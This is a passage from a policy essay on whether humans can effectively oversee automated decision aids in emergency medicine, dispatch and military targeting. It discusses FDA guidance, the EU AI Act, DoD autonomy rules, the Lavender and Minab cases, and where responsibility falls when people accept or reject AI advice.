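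Software that fails the criterion isn't banned, but it remains under the FDA's oversight as a device. In several of the agency's examples, oversight depends on the time frame. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for a program that predicts future heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will oversee the same program if the prediction covers the next 24 hours. It makes a similar distinction between software that recommends care for chronic back pain and software that recommends care for back pain after an injury. The software on the screen beside the trauma doctor would clearly be a device.

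The FDA used to apply its time test under the third criterion, which concerns whether software supports a professional's judgement or directs it. FDA officials explained at a public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that the test now applies only under the fourth. The agency is also more lenient now towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Emergency software can't benefit from this because it must also meet the other criteria.

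The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), objects that doctors routinely make time-sensitive decisions and that the FDA cites only a 2004 paper on automation bias. The FDA does state too confidently that urgency increases this bias, since experiments with time limits have given mixed results. Its point about time for review is stronger, because a doctor with two minutes can't study how a company built and tested its model. Somebody has to do that before the emergency, and the guidance gives part of this job to the regulator, much as aviation authorities test an automatic system before pilots depend on it.

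### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. These measures must suit the system's risks, setting and autonomy. Under the Act, high-risk systems include software that prioritises emergency calls, dispatches firefighters or ambulances, or triages emergency patients. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

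These duties are not yet in force because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National Law Review includes medical devices among those products. The earlier date will therefore probably apply to a dispatch program, and the later one to software inside a bedside monitor.

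Article 14 suits a correcting aid, since a doctor can disregard a warning. It is harder to apply to an automatic override that finishes in three seconds, because no one could press a stop button in time. However, the article requires oversight to suit the setting, which leaves room for testing and limits on use instead of a stop button. Staff who understand automation bias still won't see mistakes that they share with an emulating aid.

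The article sets no minimum time for review. A company could provide every control on the list and sell the system to a dispatch centre where nobody has time to use them. Regulators could use the word "effectively" to demand evidence, from realistic simulations, that staff catch errors.

### US policy on human judgement in the use of force

The US military's main policy on autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the Department of Defense last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against very fast or massed attacks don't need the directive's special senior review if operators supervise them and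 the targets are objects rather than people.

Defenders of the policy, writing in War on the Rocks, stress that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. They dislike the phrase "in the loop" because it implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. A missile crew can't reconsider after launch, so the defenders think the judgement that matters is the one a person makes beforehand, when authorising force. Human Rights Watch (2023), a critic of the policy, says the latest update failed to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 original.

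In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to set more specific rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the committee's draft defence bill would require operators to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and collect reports of failures and near misses. Fast systems need review after use, and these records would make it possible. But the draft assigns performance checks to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

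The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. A program that only recommends targets arguably falls outside it, even if officers almost always follow the recommendations.

### Is approval within seconds oversight?

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled military decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Israeli military's use of the Lavender program in Gaza is a good test of this. At one stage, Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets from their apparent links to Hamas and Islamic Jihad, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. An Israeli intelligence source told The Guardian that they spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

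The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that officers used those seconds mainly to check that the target was male. Its sources said the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names would have been mistakes. Checking that the target was male would catch some of them, but not a civilian man whom the software had mistaken for a fighter.

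The Israeli military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. If analysts did this, the 20-second approval was only the last step in a longer process and could be reasonable. The sources' account and the military's can't both describe what usually happened.

By the sources' account, the hurry is also hard to justify. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, but deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group is rarely that urgent. Spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, which about 110 analysts working full time could complete in a month. The reviews therefore took 20 seconds because of how many targets the army wanted and how many reviewers it assigned.

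More time doesn't help reviewers who have only the faulty information the software used. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the US strike was a war crime. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that a program called the Maven Smart System identified top-priority targets in the campaign. The school stood on a former military site, and *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the intelligence record did not reflect the change.

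The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and accounts conflict over the software's role. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. According to a partisan newsletter by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Bloomberg also reported that investigators blamed outdated imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* instead blame people. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* also considers human error the key factor, and cites New York Times reporting that the strike did not necessarily involve the parts of Maven that run on the language model Claude.

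Whichever account is right, a person who approved the target from the old record had little reason to doubt it. Semafor notes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public information showed a school there. A reviewer could have noticed the change by comparing old and new images, but not by spending another ten minutes on the old file. US Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Such a tool would be a correcting aid, and it could help if it draws on recent images instead of the same database.

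Supporters of targeting software also need evidence that it reduces harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no sign that this reduced harm. Civilian harm increased, but changes in the fighting may have caused that, so the increase doesn't show that the software made matters worse.

An army could test whether its reviewers provide oversight. It could add to their queue some files that it knows are wrong, make sure that nobody can act on them, and count how many the reviewers reject. If 10 per cent of the recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject almost none, their approval is a formality, however long each review takes.

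### Who answers for accepted and rejected advice

The military technology expert Noah Sylvia told The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that AI could have played a role at Minab, but that if nobody had updated the intelligence, the error was ultimately human. But the person who approves a strike may not be the one who keeps the intelligence up to date. According to EconoTimes, the retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, which tells us little about who should have caught the mistake.

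People should be held responsible for what they could have known and done in the time they had. Suppose a dispatcher ignores an alert and the patient turns out to have had a cardiac arrest. Most alerts in Copenhagen were false, so dispatchers often had good reason to doubt them. The ambulance service set the alert threshold and let dispatchers decide how to respond, so it should be held responsible for many of these missed arrests. A dispatcher who also ignored clear signs from the caller would bear more of the blame.

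The same reasoning applies to a doctor who accepts wrong advice. If she had time to look at the patient and the advice contradicted what she could see, she should have questioned it. If the advice arrived ten seconds before she had to act, and the company had overstated the system's accuracy, most of the responsibility lies with the company and the hospital that bought the system. When an aid that imitates experts repeats a mistake that the whole profession makes, the hospital should be held responsible for not checking the aid against patient outcomes.

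A hospital also has to avoid punishing only one kind of mistake. If it investigates doctors who reject correct advice but excuses those who accept wrong advice, a doctor who is almost sure that the software is wrong can still protect herself by obeying it. Several of the trauma clinicians already feared legal trouble if they ignored a recommendation. Under such a policy, the software would come close to overriding doctors automatically, even though a doctor would still sign each decision. If the hospital investigated only those who accept wrong advice, doctors would have a reason to ignore the aid.

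An operator who had no time to intervene should not take the blame when a real automatic override activates falsely. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who is blamed despite having little control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Responsibility belongs to those who built the system, approved it and decided where it could act. To find out what any of these people could have done, investigators need to know what the system displayed, when, and how long the operator had left to respond.
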